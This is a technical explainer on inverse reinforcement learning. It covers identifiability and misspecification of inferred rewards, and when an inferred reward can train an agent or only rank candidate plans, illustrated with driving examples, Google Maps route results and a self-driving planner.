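# Inferred rewards from inverse reinforcement learning: when they can train an agent and when they only rank plans

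## Inverse reinforcement learning and the uses of an inferred reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The term also refers to methods for solving this problem. The input is a record of what somebody did, such as the routes taxi drivers took across a city. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. An IRL method chooses these numbers so that the recorded behaviour is a good way to earn reward.

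Much of the interest in IRL comes from the difficulty of writing a good reward function by hand. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver weighs speed against following distance, keeps away from the kerb, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down the weights, whereas showing somebody how to drive is much easier. Researchers in AI alignment took up IRL for a related reason. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both receive reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

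An engineer can use an inferred reward function to score plans that another program has drawn up, or to train a new agent. A function that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for the other.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

A driver going from home to the station illustrates the basic terms. The state is the road segment the car is on, and the actions are the turns open to the driver at the next junction. The dynamics are the rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action. They are trivial on a road map, where a left turn leads to one particular street, but not on ice, where the car may slide. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including streets the driver never meant to enter. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that makes up one trip, and a candidate plan is a trajectory that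 nobody has carried out yet.

The reward is a number for each state, or for each action in a state. Driving costs time, fuel and patience, so most segments on the way to the station carry a negative reward. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory τ gives its return:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81. Route-choice models often omit discounting (γ = 1) and treat the destination as a state where the car stays without further penalty.

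The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the average return that the policy collects from there onwards. A state can have a low reward but a high value, as when a slow, congested slip road leads to an empty motorway. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. The states, actions, dynamics, discount and reward together form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

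In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a given reward. It acts, receives rewards, and changes its policy to collect more of them. Reward in this classical sense is a signal that changes what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward from behaviour.

### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an observer knows everything in the decision process except the reward, and that the observed behaviour is optimal. The task is to find a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal. They first treated the case where the observer knows the entire policy, then the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

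For the first case they proved an exact condition, which Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, sets out. Label the actions so that the observed policy always chooses a₁, and let P with an action's name stand for the table of transition probabilities under that action. The policy is optimal for a list of state rewards R if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

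The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the policy's value function, written as a list with one entry per state. For a driver, the inequality means that at every junction, the expert's turn leads to streets at least as valuable as those any other turn leads to. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added a preference for those that most sharply distinguish the observed policy from the alternatives.

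Their reason for inferring a reward, rather than copying the driver's turns, was that the reward function, more than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If roadworks close the high street, directions that run along it are useless, but knowing how much the driver minds delay, hills and tolls still makes it possible to pick the best detour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) also argues that even a small change in the noise of the environment can spoil a learned policy, which there is no straightforward way to revise, while the reward function stays usable.

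Abbeel and Ng rightly call this claim a presupposition of the field. It is plausible for the true reward, the one the driver acts on, but nobody has that function outside synthetic experiments. An IRL method returns an inferred reward, and we need a further argument to show that the inferred reward transfers as the true one would.

### Performing like the expert without the expert's reward

Four years after Ng and Russell's paper, Abbeel and Ng showed that an engineer can achieve a lot without identifying the expert's reward. They aimed for a policy that performs as well as the expert under that unknown reward, and called this apprenticeship learning.

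Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a road segment is a motorway or whether a turn crosses traffic. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average, and its value is the weighted sum of those totals. A new policy that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore has the same value as the expert's policy, whatever the weights. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1.

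The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when the widest margin has shrunk to ε, and Abbeel and Ng proved an upper limit on the number of rounds this takes. The designer can then inspect the collection and choose one policy, or mix several by drawing one at random at the start of each trip.

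Each round of this procedure uses a reward in the classical sense, since reinforcement learning optimizes it, but the guarantee applies to the collection of policies. Abbeel and Ng say that the guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations and that their method need not recover the true reward. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a commentary from the alignment literature, compares each round's "reward function" to a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. In the final round, the classifier has almost no difference left to detect, because at least one policy in the collection already scores within ε of the expert. An engineer who kept only the final reward weights would have no guarantee about a new agent trained on them.

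### The maximum-entropy model

Real drivers miss turnings and change their minds, so no sensible reward makes all of their behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption of optimality with a probability for every trajectory:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) × ∏ T(s′ | s, a)

The first factor makes trajectories with a higher return exponentially more likely. The second is the product of the probabilities of each transition under the dynamics T, so a trajectory that depends on an unlikely transition is correspondingly less likely, however high its return. On a road map, every transition is certain, so the second factor equals 1. Suppose three routes to the station have returns of −10, −11 and −13. The model then gives them probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. Two routes with equal returns always get equal probabilities.

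The name "maximum entropy" comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Many distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average feature totals, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one that adds no further preference. The derivation is exact when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, the formula is an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles randomness differently. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the demonstrator as maximising return plus a bonus for randomising between actions, so a wrong turn can be modelled as a random mistake.

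The method fits the reward by adjusting its weights to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. If the drivers covered more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. At the best fit, the predicted totals equal the observed ones, so maximizing the trips' probability also satisfies Abbeel and Ng's matching condition.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using GPS traces that covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, on a map of over 300,000 road segments. They tested the model on trips held back from the fitting, giving it only the start and end points. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. To save computation, they compared the drivers' routes only with a limited class of reasonably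 good paths. This affects what the reward is good for, because nothing in the fitting checks whether the weights on the 22 route features also give sensible scores to absurd routes, though they may well do so.

### Ranking, planning and training

The uses of an inferred reward differ in how widely they search for behaviour that scores well. In the narrowest, called ranking use here, a program receives a set of candidate plans, computes the return of each under the inferred reward, and chooses the best, without the agent learning anything. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving planner of this kind, built at the company Motional. The planner generates a varied set of trajectories, discards those that fail a safety filter, and scores the rest with a model fitted by maximum-entropy IRL to more than 500 hours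 of expert driving in Las Vegas. The car's controller then follows the trajectory with the best score. The model only has to rank a good trajectory first among the candidates. If it would also give a high score to a dangerous manoeuvre that the generator never proposes, the error goes unnoticed and does not affect the choice of trajectory.

The related planner in *TreeIRL* (2025) shows that a system can include reinforcement learning and still use its inferred reward only to rank plans. A tree search generates the trajectories. The neural network that accompanies the search was trained with 40 million steps of reinforcement learning on the search's own decision problem, in a simulator where one car follows another. The IRL scorer then picks among the finished trajectories.

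Planning by search can consider more plans than anyone could list. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) explains that the method exploits the structure of the road network because there are too many routes between two points to list. Google's engineers compute the inferred reward of every road segment once and store the results. Whenever a user asks for directions, a fast graph search finds the route with the highest return. Each new destination creates a slightly different decision process, but the same stored rewards work for all of them. This is a mild example of the claimed transferability of rewards, because the roads and the dynamics stay the same. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, reports that suggested driving routes exactly matched the routes people took 15.9 per cent more often than under the previous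 system.

A search can also reach any segment on the map, including those where the inferred reward is wrong. Barnes describes a road in Nottingham that Google Maps had marked as private property because of a large gate, so it sent drivers on a longer detour. The gate is almost never closed and people drove through regularly, so the IRL method put a large positive reward on that one segment, which returned the suggested route to the road. The reward was correct in this case, but a mistaken reward of the same size would have redirected traffic just as effectively.

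The widest use of an inferred reward is training, in which an engineer gives the reward to a reinforcement-learning algorithm as the signal that changes the policy. The best-known early example is a remote-controlled helicopter. Arora and Doshi recount that researchers used IRL to infer an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning on that reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that avoided collisions and changed lanes much as people do in a simulated driving task. The procedure that extracted the reward already included a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action, so the agent's good driving is weak evidence that the finished reward would train a different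 agent from scratch. The same doubt applies to adversarial IRL, a later family of methods that trains a reward and a policy against each other.

An agent trained from scratch performs badly at first and reaches states that no expert visited. The inferred reward has to be useful in those states too, because it determines how the policy changes. If the reward is too high somewhere, the agent will tend to learn to go there. Ranking plans doesn't create this feedback loop, because the scores don't affect which plans the generator produces.

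Planning by search has features of both training and ranking. Like training, it looks for the maximum over an enormous range of behaviour, so it can find the places where the reward is wrong. Like ranking, it produces no learned policy. It also uses dynamics that the planner already has, so the reward doesn't have to guide a long period of trial and error. Planning and training differ little in small problems. When the dynamics are known and there are few states, a planner and a successful learner arrive at equally good policies, and Abbeel and Ng used an exact planner for the reinforcement-learning step of their algorithm in their grid-world experiments. The difference grows when the agent has to learn from experience in a world too large to solve exactly.

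Suppose an inferred reward identifies the right route in every list tested. What else must be true for a new agent trained only on that reward to drive well, and what experiment would show it? We also need to explain how a reward can train a good agent and still rank a list of plans in the wrong order.

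## What demonstrations reveal about a reward and what they leave open

Suppose an observer records a driver without error for years, at every junction and in all kinds of traffic. The observer will learn the driver's policy but not the driver's reward function. Skalse's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the informal reason that people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the competing reward functions all predict the same recordings.

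How much this matters depends on which reward functions remain possible and what an engineer wants to do with whichever one an IRL method returns.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The all-zero reward, which Ng and Russell's condition allows, fits any driver. A reward of 1 for the turn that the driver usually takes at each junction, and 0 for every other turn, reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly but contains no information about delay, hills or tolls. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions solutions of both kinds.

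Multiplying a reward by a positive number also doesn't change the optimal policies. A driver who loses 1 unit of reward for each minute and 3 for each toll has the same best routes as a driver who loses 10 and 30. The unknown scale is usually harmless, but an engineer who adds a hand-written safety penalty to an inferred reward needs to know it, since a penalty of 20 is equivalent to 20 minutes for the first driver but only 2 for the second.

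A less obvious family of equivalent rewards comes from reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to help it learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer starts with a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward r for a move from state s to state s′ with

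r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Over a trajectory of n steps, the extra terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, and the sum telescopes to give

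R′(τ) = R(τ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If the trajectory ends in a terminal state, such as the station, the usual convention sets the potential there to zero. In both cases, a complete trajectory has the shaped return R(τ) − Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore shifts the returns of all trajectories from the same starting point by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is best or the differences between their returns.

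The cancellation also explains why cruder bonuses go wrong. If an engineer adds a reward of 1 whenever the car moves closer to the station, with no penalty for moving away, the car can collect the bonus repeatedly by driving round the block. With a potential and γ = 1, a full lap adds zero. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that no potential can produce. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains the converse result that any change other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping may make the agent's policy suboptimal, unless the engineer knows more about the decision process.

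Shaping can still affect learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potential. A good potential is therefore like a good first guess. In IRL, though, the observer would need to discover the potential, and optimal behaviour does not reveal it.

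### What a driver's mistakes reveal

A driver who always takes the best turn shows which turn is best, but not by how much. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about deterministic experts in general. A driver who sometimes takes the second-best turn reveals more about how much better the best one is, provided the observer knows how such choices arise.

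Cao and colleagues analyse an entropy-regularised expert, the kind of demonstrator that maximum causal entropy IRL assumes. The number λ sets the size of the bonus for randomising. Such an expert takes every action with some probability:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ)

Here V(s) is the best achievable value from state s, with the bonus included, and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] is the value of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. E[·] denotes the average over possible next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

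r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

With enough data, the observer knows π and the dynamics, and we can assume that λ and γ are known too. The value function V is the only missing piece. One might hope that just one V would be consistent with the observed policy, but Cao and colleagues proved that every V is. For any function v whatsoever, the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

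has π as its entropy-regularised optimal policy and v as its value function.

Their proof uses the difference between v and the actual value function of the reward built from it. In the state where this difference is largest, the equations imply that it is at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive, because γ is less than 1. The same argument in the state where the difference is smallest shows that it can't be negative, so the two functions are equal in every state.

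Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 junctions and three turns at each, the reward has 300 numbers. The probabilities at each junction must sum to 1, so the policy gives only 200 independent numbers. The missing 100 are the values v(s), one for each junction.

Suppose a driver leaving home turns into the high street 80 per cent of the time and onto the ring road 20 per cent of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward of about −0.22 for the high street and −1.61 for the ring road. Setting v to 10 on the high street and zero elsewhere lowers the reward for turning into the high street to −9.22, far below that for the ring road, and raises the rewards for the next turn, out of the high street, by 10. Both versions predict exactly the same driving, although the driver likes turning into the high street in the first and dislikes it in the second,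 doing it only for the rewards that follow.

Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of IRL. The terms containing v are a form of potential-based shaping, with Φ = −v and the next state's potential averaged over possible next states. When v is zero, the inferred reward is λ log π, which restates the policy. It equals Q − V, the advantage of each action under the entropy-regularised objective.

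A deadline can supply the missing information. On the last step, the only future the driver has to consider is the final destination. If the observer knows what the destination is worth, the last choice shows how the immediate rewards of the available turns compare, and earlier choices show how the states compare. Extending work by Kim and co-workers, Cao and colleagues proved that such data can identify a reward that doesn't vary with time, up to an added constant. This requires that the driver can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that different sequences of turns produce sufficiently varied patterns of time spent in each state. Observing choices made under the same reward but with two discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can also identify the reward up to a constant.

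Without such extra information, a method has to choose one reward from the set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly chooses a least-squares solution as the reward to estimate. This choice makes the estimation problem well defined, but it isn't evidence that the driver's own reward is the least-squares one.

### Ambiguity depends on the use

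Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that an engineer often doesn't need the exact reward. Let f(R) stand for the unlimited data that a demonstrator with reward R would produce, and g(R) for whatever the engineer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy or a ranking of plans. An IRL method may return any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). This ambiguity is harmless exactly when every such R′ also satisfies g(R′) = g(R). The same data can therefore determine the reward well enough for one g but not for another.

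For the entropy-regularised driver, the leftover ambiguity is harmless if the engineer wants an optimal policy for the same roads, because shaping preserves the optimal policies. But it can change the ranking of plans that stop partway.

Two routes lead from home to the station, with γ = 1. Route one passes through a middle state, earning 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. Route two takes a single step and earns 0.5. If the middle state is given a potential of 5, and home and the station a potential of 0, route one's first step earns 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 and its second earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4.

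| | Route one, first step | Route one, second step | Route one, complete | Route two, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shaped reward | 5 | −4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The complete routes keep their scores, so an optimal agent takes route one under either reward. But the shaping reverses the ranking of partial plans. A planner that compares the routes after one step prefers route two under the true reward, by 0.5 to 0, and route one under the shaped reward, by 5 to 0.5.

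With this shaped reward, the short-sighted planner happens to choose the better route. A potential of −5 would have favoured route two even more strongly than the true reward does, and demonstrations fit both potentials equally well. One-step scores are reliable if the potential is the optimal value function, which is 1 at home, 1 in the middle state and 0 at the station. Both steps of route one then score 0 and route two scores −0.5. These scores are the actions' advantages, so a negative score measures how much value a plan has already lost.

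The telescoping formula also shows when partial plans are safe to compare. Shaping changes a partial plan's score by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). This change is the same for all candidates that start in the same state, run for the same number of steps and stop in the same state, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If the plans stop in different states, the change can differ between them and alter the ranking.

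When outcomes are random, an inferred reward can rank complete trips incorrectly even if it gives every policy the right value. Suppose a car crossing an icy bridge is equally likely to skid or to cross safely, and the true reward is −10 for a skid and 0 for a safe crossing. An inferred reward that swaps these two numbers has the same average, −5, so every policy keeps its value. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution, and they proved that an entropy-regularised expert's policy determines the reward only up to S′-redistribution and potential-based shaping. Training an agent on the swapped reward in the same environment leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but a program that uses it to score recorded trips will rate a skid above an otherwise identical safe crossing.

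An optimal driver's choices leave even more of the reward undetermined. The observer can choose any value function and then make each non-optimal action worse than the best one by any positive amount. Suppose the driver always takes a route with a return of −10, and the two alternatives have true returns of −11 and −13. An inferred reward may give the three routes −10, −500 and −10.1. An optimal agent will still take the first route. But if the program that draws up candidate plans omits that route, the route with a true return of −13 will score higher than the one with −11. Skalse and colleagues note a similar danger in training, where real algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy. It may therefore be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not only the best ones.

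Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards order all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. An entropy-regularised expert's behaviour therefore reveals the order of all policies if the observer models it correctly, but an optimal expert's behaviour does not.

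Asking people to compare trajectories can reveal information about the reward that demonstrations don't. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of partial trajectories let an observer recover the reward of every possible transition, provided that people make more mistakes when the returns are close and do so according to a known formula. The mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how much the returns differ. Comparing only complete trajectories leaves some shaping undetected.

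If people never make mistakes, their comparisons reveal only an order, which can be enough for ranking but not for training. For example, a driver can take either a bridge, which is clear half the time and jammed half the time, or a ring road. The true rewards are −2 for the clear bridge, −12 for the jammed bridge and −8 for the ring road. The bridge averages −7, so it is the better choice. An inferred reward of −2, −20 and −8 keeps the same order, so it ranks finished trips perfectly, but it gives the bridge an average of −11. An agent trained on this reward would learn to take the ring road.

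### A driver of unknown rationality

The results above assume that the observer knows how the driver turns a reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It represents the driver's reasoning, including any biases, as a planner p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The observer knows the policy π and has to find a planner and a reward for which p(R) = π.

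Any reward is compatible with the observed policy π if the observer pairs it with a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. A driver who takes the quickest route to the station may want to get there soon and plan well, or may want to be late and plan terribly. Watching the driver in other towns doesn't show which is true, since a terrible planner may be terrible everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent with no assumptions about the driver's rationality can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy, because every policy has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward.

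Preferring simpler explanations is not enough to identify the driver's reward, even if a driver who tries to be late and always fails seems an absurd hypothesis. This is the main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, which measures the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Several useless explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always returns π. Another combines a reward of 1 for each action the driver takes with a planner that maximises only the immediate reward.

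Worse, any sensible explanation has an almost equally simple alternative in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the sign of every reward it is given. This ambiguity undermines both uses of an inferred reward, because a ranking under the negated reward would put the worst route first, and a competent agent trained on it would learn to do what the driver most wants to avoid.

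One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to languages that express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in short programs. They also conjecture, with only qualitative support, that a sensible account of human behaviour is more complex than the useless ones because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts and in which situations. But the result about negated rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that a preference for simplicity won't identify the reward.

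Armstrong and Mindermann say their finding is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. They propose building such "normative assumptions" into IRL. Standard models already include a crude one, that the driver is roughly rational, which rules out the explanation that the driver wants to be late. Few people would object to that in road navigation. The assumption is less secure when a driver never uses a certain shortcut, because the driver may dislike the street or may not know it exists.

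Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that in 2019 Shah and co-workers also tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward, and concluded that the approach has significant practical challenges.

### A slightly wrong model of the driver

Most IRL methods assume a model of the expert, and the model is bound to be somewhat wrong. For example, standard models discount the future exponentially, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate rewards. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an informal introduction to the topic, asks whether the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. If it does, IRL may be a feasible way to learn human preferences, but if it doesn't, the essay argues that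 "we should probably give up on IRL".

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper found that how wrong the observer's model of the expert can be depends on the model and on what the inferred reward has to preserve. If the observer assumes the expert is optimal, that assumption must be exactly right. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. To get the order of all policies right, however, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the expert is. None of the standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics.

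*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies. Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, as measured by a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

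Some algebra shows where this sensitivity comes from. Suppose the observer fits a reward using a discount factor of 0.90, and an engineer then trains an agent with 0.91. The fitted reward may contain any amount of shaping for 0.90, which we can rewrite as

0.90 Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.91 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01 Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is harmless shaping for the new agent. The rest is a real penalty for entering s′. If the potential there is 1,000, the penalty is 10, which is enough to make the agent avoid a road the driver was happy to use. The demonstrations don't limit how large the potential can be.

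The same paper proves that small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. If the rewards are tiny compared with the noise in the driver's choices, a reward and its negative both produce nearly random driving. A small error in the measured turn frequencies can then reverse the inferred preferences.

These worst-case results show that large errors are possible, but not that they are common. Restricting the set of allowed rewards may exclude the worst cases. For example, a weighted sum of 22 road features, like the one fitted to the Pittsburgh taxi data, can't represent an arbitrary potential on 300,000 road segments. But Skalse and Abate point out that the restricted set also has to contain the true reward, which is hard to ensure. They also report experimental evidence from Chan and co-workers in 2021 that wrong models of the expert can cause large errors in the inferred reward,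 but that making the models more accurate reduces those errors.

Correctly predicting the driver's next trip is only weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the learner chooses a reward that reproduces the observed policy when combined with the learner's own model of the expert, even if that model is wrong. Errors in the reward and the model can cancel, so that every prediction on familiar roads is correct. They stop cancelling when an engineer gives the reward to an agent that plans differently from the model.

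## Using an inferred reward to choose among candidate plans

An IRL method returns one of many equivalent rewards, and an engineer may not be able to tell which one. The engineer can still use it to rank plans, because much of the difference between these rewards is in how they score plans that the generator will never propose.

### What ranking demands of the reward

In each cycle, a generator proposes candidate plans τ₁, …, τₖ from the current state. A ranking planner computes each plan's return under the inferred reward and carries out the one with the highest return. A self-driving car follows only the beginning of the chosen plan before starting the next cycle with new candidates. Developers of language models do something similar when they use a scoring model to pick the best of several drafted answers.

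The choice is correct whenever the candidate with the highest inferred return also has the highest true return. If three routes have true returns of −10, −11 and −13, an inferred reward that gives them returns of 900, 2 and 1 still selects the best route, even though these values are far from the true ones. If every candidate's inferred return is within ε of its true return, the chosen plan's true return is at most 2ε below that of the best candidate. The worst case occurs when the inferred return is ε too high for the chosen plan and ε too low for the best one.

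However good the reward is, the planner can't choose a plan that the generator left out. In terms of true returns, the total loss is

(best possible plan − best candidate) + (best candidate − chosen plan).

The first bracket depends only on the generator, and the second depends on how well the reward ranks the candidate plans. Even a perfect reward can't improve a list of bad plans, and if the generator proposes only good plans, the choice among them matters little. Good performance by the whole system is therefore weak evidence that the reward ranks plans well, unless someone also measures how performance changes with a different generator or scoring rule.

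Many systems add a hand-written filter that removes dangerous candidates before scoring. This makes the requirement on the reward slightly stricter, because the filter may remove the plan that would have ranked first, so the reward must also order the remaining plans correctly.

### The right order of outcomes and the wrong gamble

The bridge and ring road example showed that a reward can rank finished trips correctly and still mislead an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes. A simpler example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a trip earns reward only at the end, with a true return of 0, 6 or 10, and an IRL method infers the squares of these values, 0, 36 and 100. The order is the same, so a planner choosing among known outcomes will always pick the best one.

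Now let the planner choose between a sure 6 and an even gamble on 0 or 10.

| | Sure outcome | Even gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 6 | 5 | Sure outcome |
| Squared return | 36 | 50 | Gamble |

The same mistake occurs at other odds. If the gamble pays 10 with probability p, its true average is 10p, which beats 6 when p is above 0.6. Under the squared reward, its average is 100p, which beats 36 when p is above 0.36. For every probability between 0.36 and 0.6, an agent that maximises the squared reward takes a gamble it should refuse. Taking square roots instead makes the agent too cautious, because the gamble then has to succeed more than 77 per cent of the time to look worthwhile.

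The agent needs to know where 6 lies between the other two outcomes, which is 60 per cent of the way from 0 to 10. Adding a constant to all three returns or multiplying them by a positive number preserves this position. Squaring the returns moves the middle outcome to 36 per cent, and taking their square roots moves it to 77 per cent. A planner that only ranks plans can therefore also choose wrongly if it averages each plan's score over several possible futures.

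### Route choice in Google Maps

A route planner only needs to know how routes rank, because each turn on a road map has a predictable outcome. Google Maps searches the whole road network instead of scoring a short list, but *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* still filters out routes with moves forbidden on the map by giving those moves a reward of minus infinity.

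The paper's results include a reward that is good at choosing routes and poor at describing drivers. Google's researchers fitted several reward models to trips in nine cities, starting each from the same hand-tuned model of travel times and penalties. They measured how often the highest-return route matched the driver's route from end to end. They also measured the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the drivers' actual routes less probable. These are the results for car trips with the paper's own IRL algorithm, which models drivers who weigh alternatives over the next few moves and then follow the best route:

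| Reward model | Exact route match | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| Separate number for each permitted move | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus separate numbers | 50.3% | 2.88 |

The model that has a separate number for each permitted move from one road segment to the next matches more routes exactly than the one that uses a weighted sum of features, but its negative log-likelihood is almost seven times as high. The two measures can disagree because an exact match depends only on which route ranks first, while the likelihood depends on the gaps between the scores. A trip to which the model gives an extremely low probability counts as only one missed match, but it can dominate the negative log-likelihood.

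The worldwide driving model combined the neural network with the separate numbers, for a total of 360 million parameters. Fitting it took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time and used about 110 million trips. Its suggestions exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6 per cent of test trips, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-tuned model, a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent. Always suggesting the fastest route would have matched 38.9 per cent. An exact match is a strict standard, because a difference anywhere on the route counts as a miss. On average, the suggestions overlapped with 72 per cent of the driver's route.

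The trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so the directions probably influenced their routes. If anything, this should favour the older system in the comparison. The paper also acknowledges that the fitted reward will contain some preferences that drivers don't have, because even careful filtering leaves poor routes in the data.

Searching over all routes requires a safeguard that choosing from a short list doesn't. If the rewards round a loop of streets added up to a positive number, the route with the highest return would go round that loop for ever. The researchers prevent this by keeping all rewards at or below zero. The large positive reward on the gated road in Nottingham therefore presumably cancels a mistaken penalty, leaving the road's total at or below zero.

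Success at choosing routes on this map is little evidence about whether the reward would transfer. A number learned for one road in Nottingham contains no information about a road in another town, or about how drivers trade delay against hills. The neural network's weights could in principle apply to new roads, but the network alone matched fewer routes. The worldwide model also consists of separate regional models, which predict less well outside their own regions. This is not a problem for Google's purpose, because the map already contains the roads where people will ask for directions.

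### Scoring trajectories in a self-driving car

Motional's planner, which Phan-Minh and colleagues call DriveIRL, has to deal with other road users, and no map can list everything they might do. Its generator usually proposes 50 to 150 trajectories. Each follows the planned route at a constant acceleration, ranging from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to moderate acceleration at 1.5, and steers the car smoothly back to the centre of its lane if it has drifted. The generator therefore ensures that every candidate follows the route and is physically possible for the car before the inferred reward is applied.

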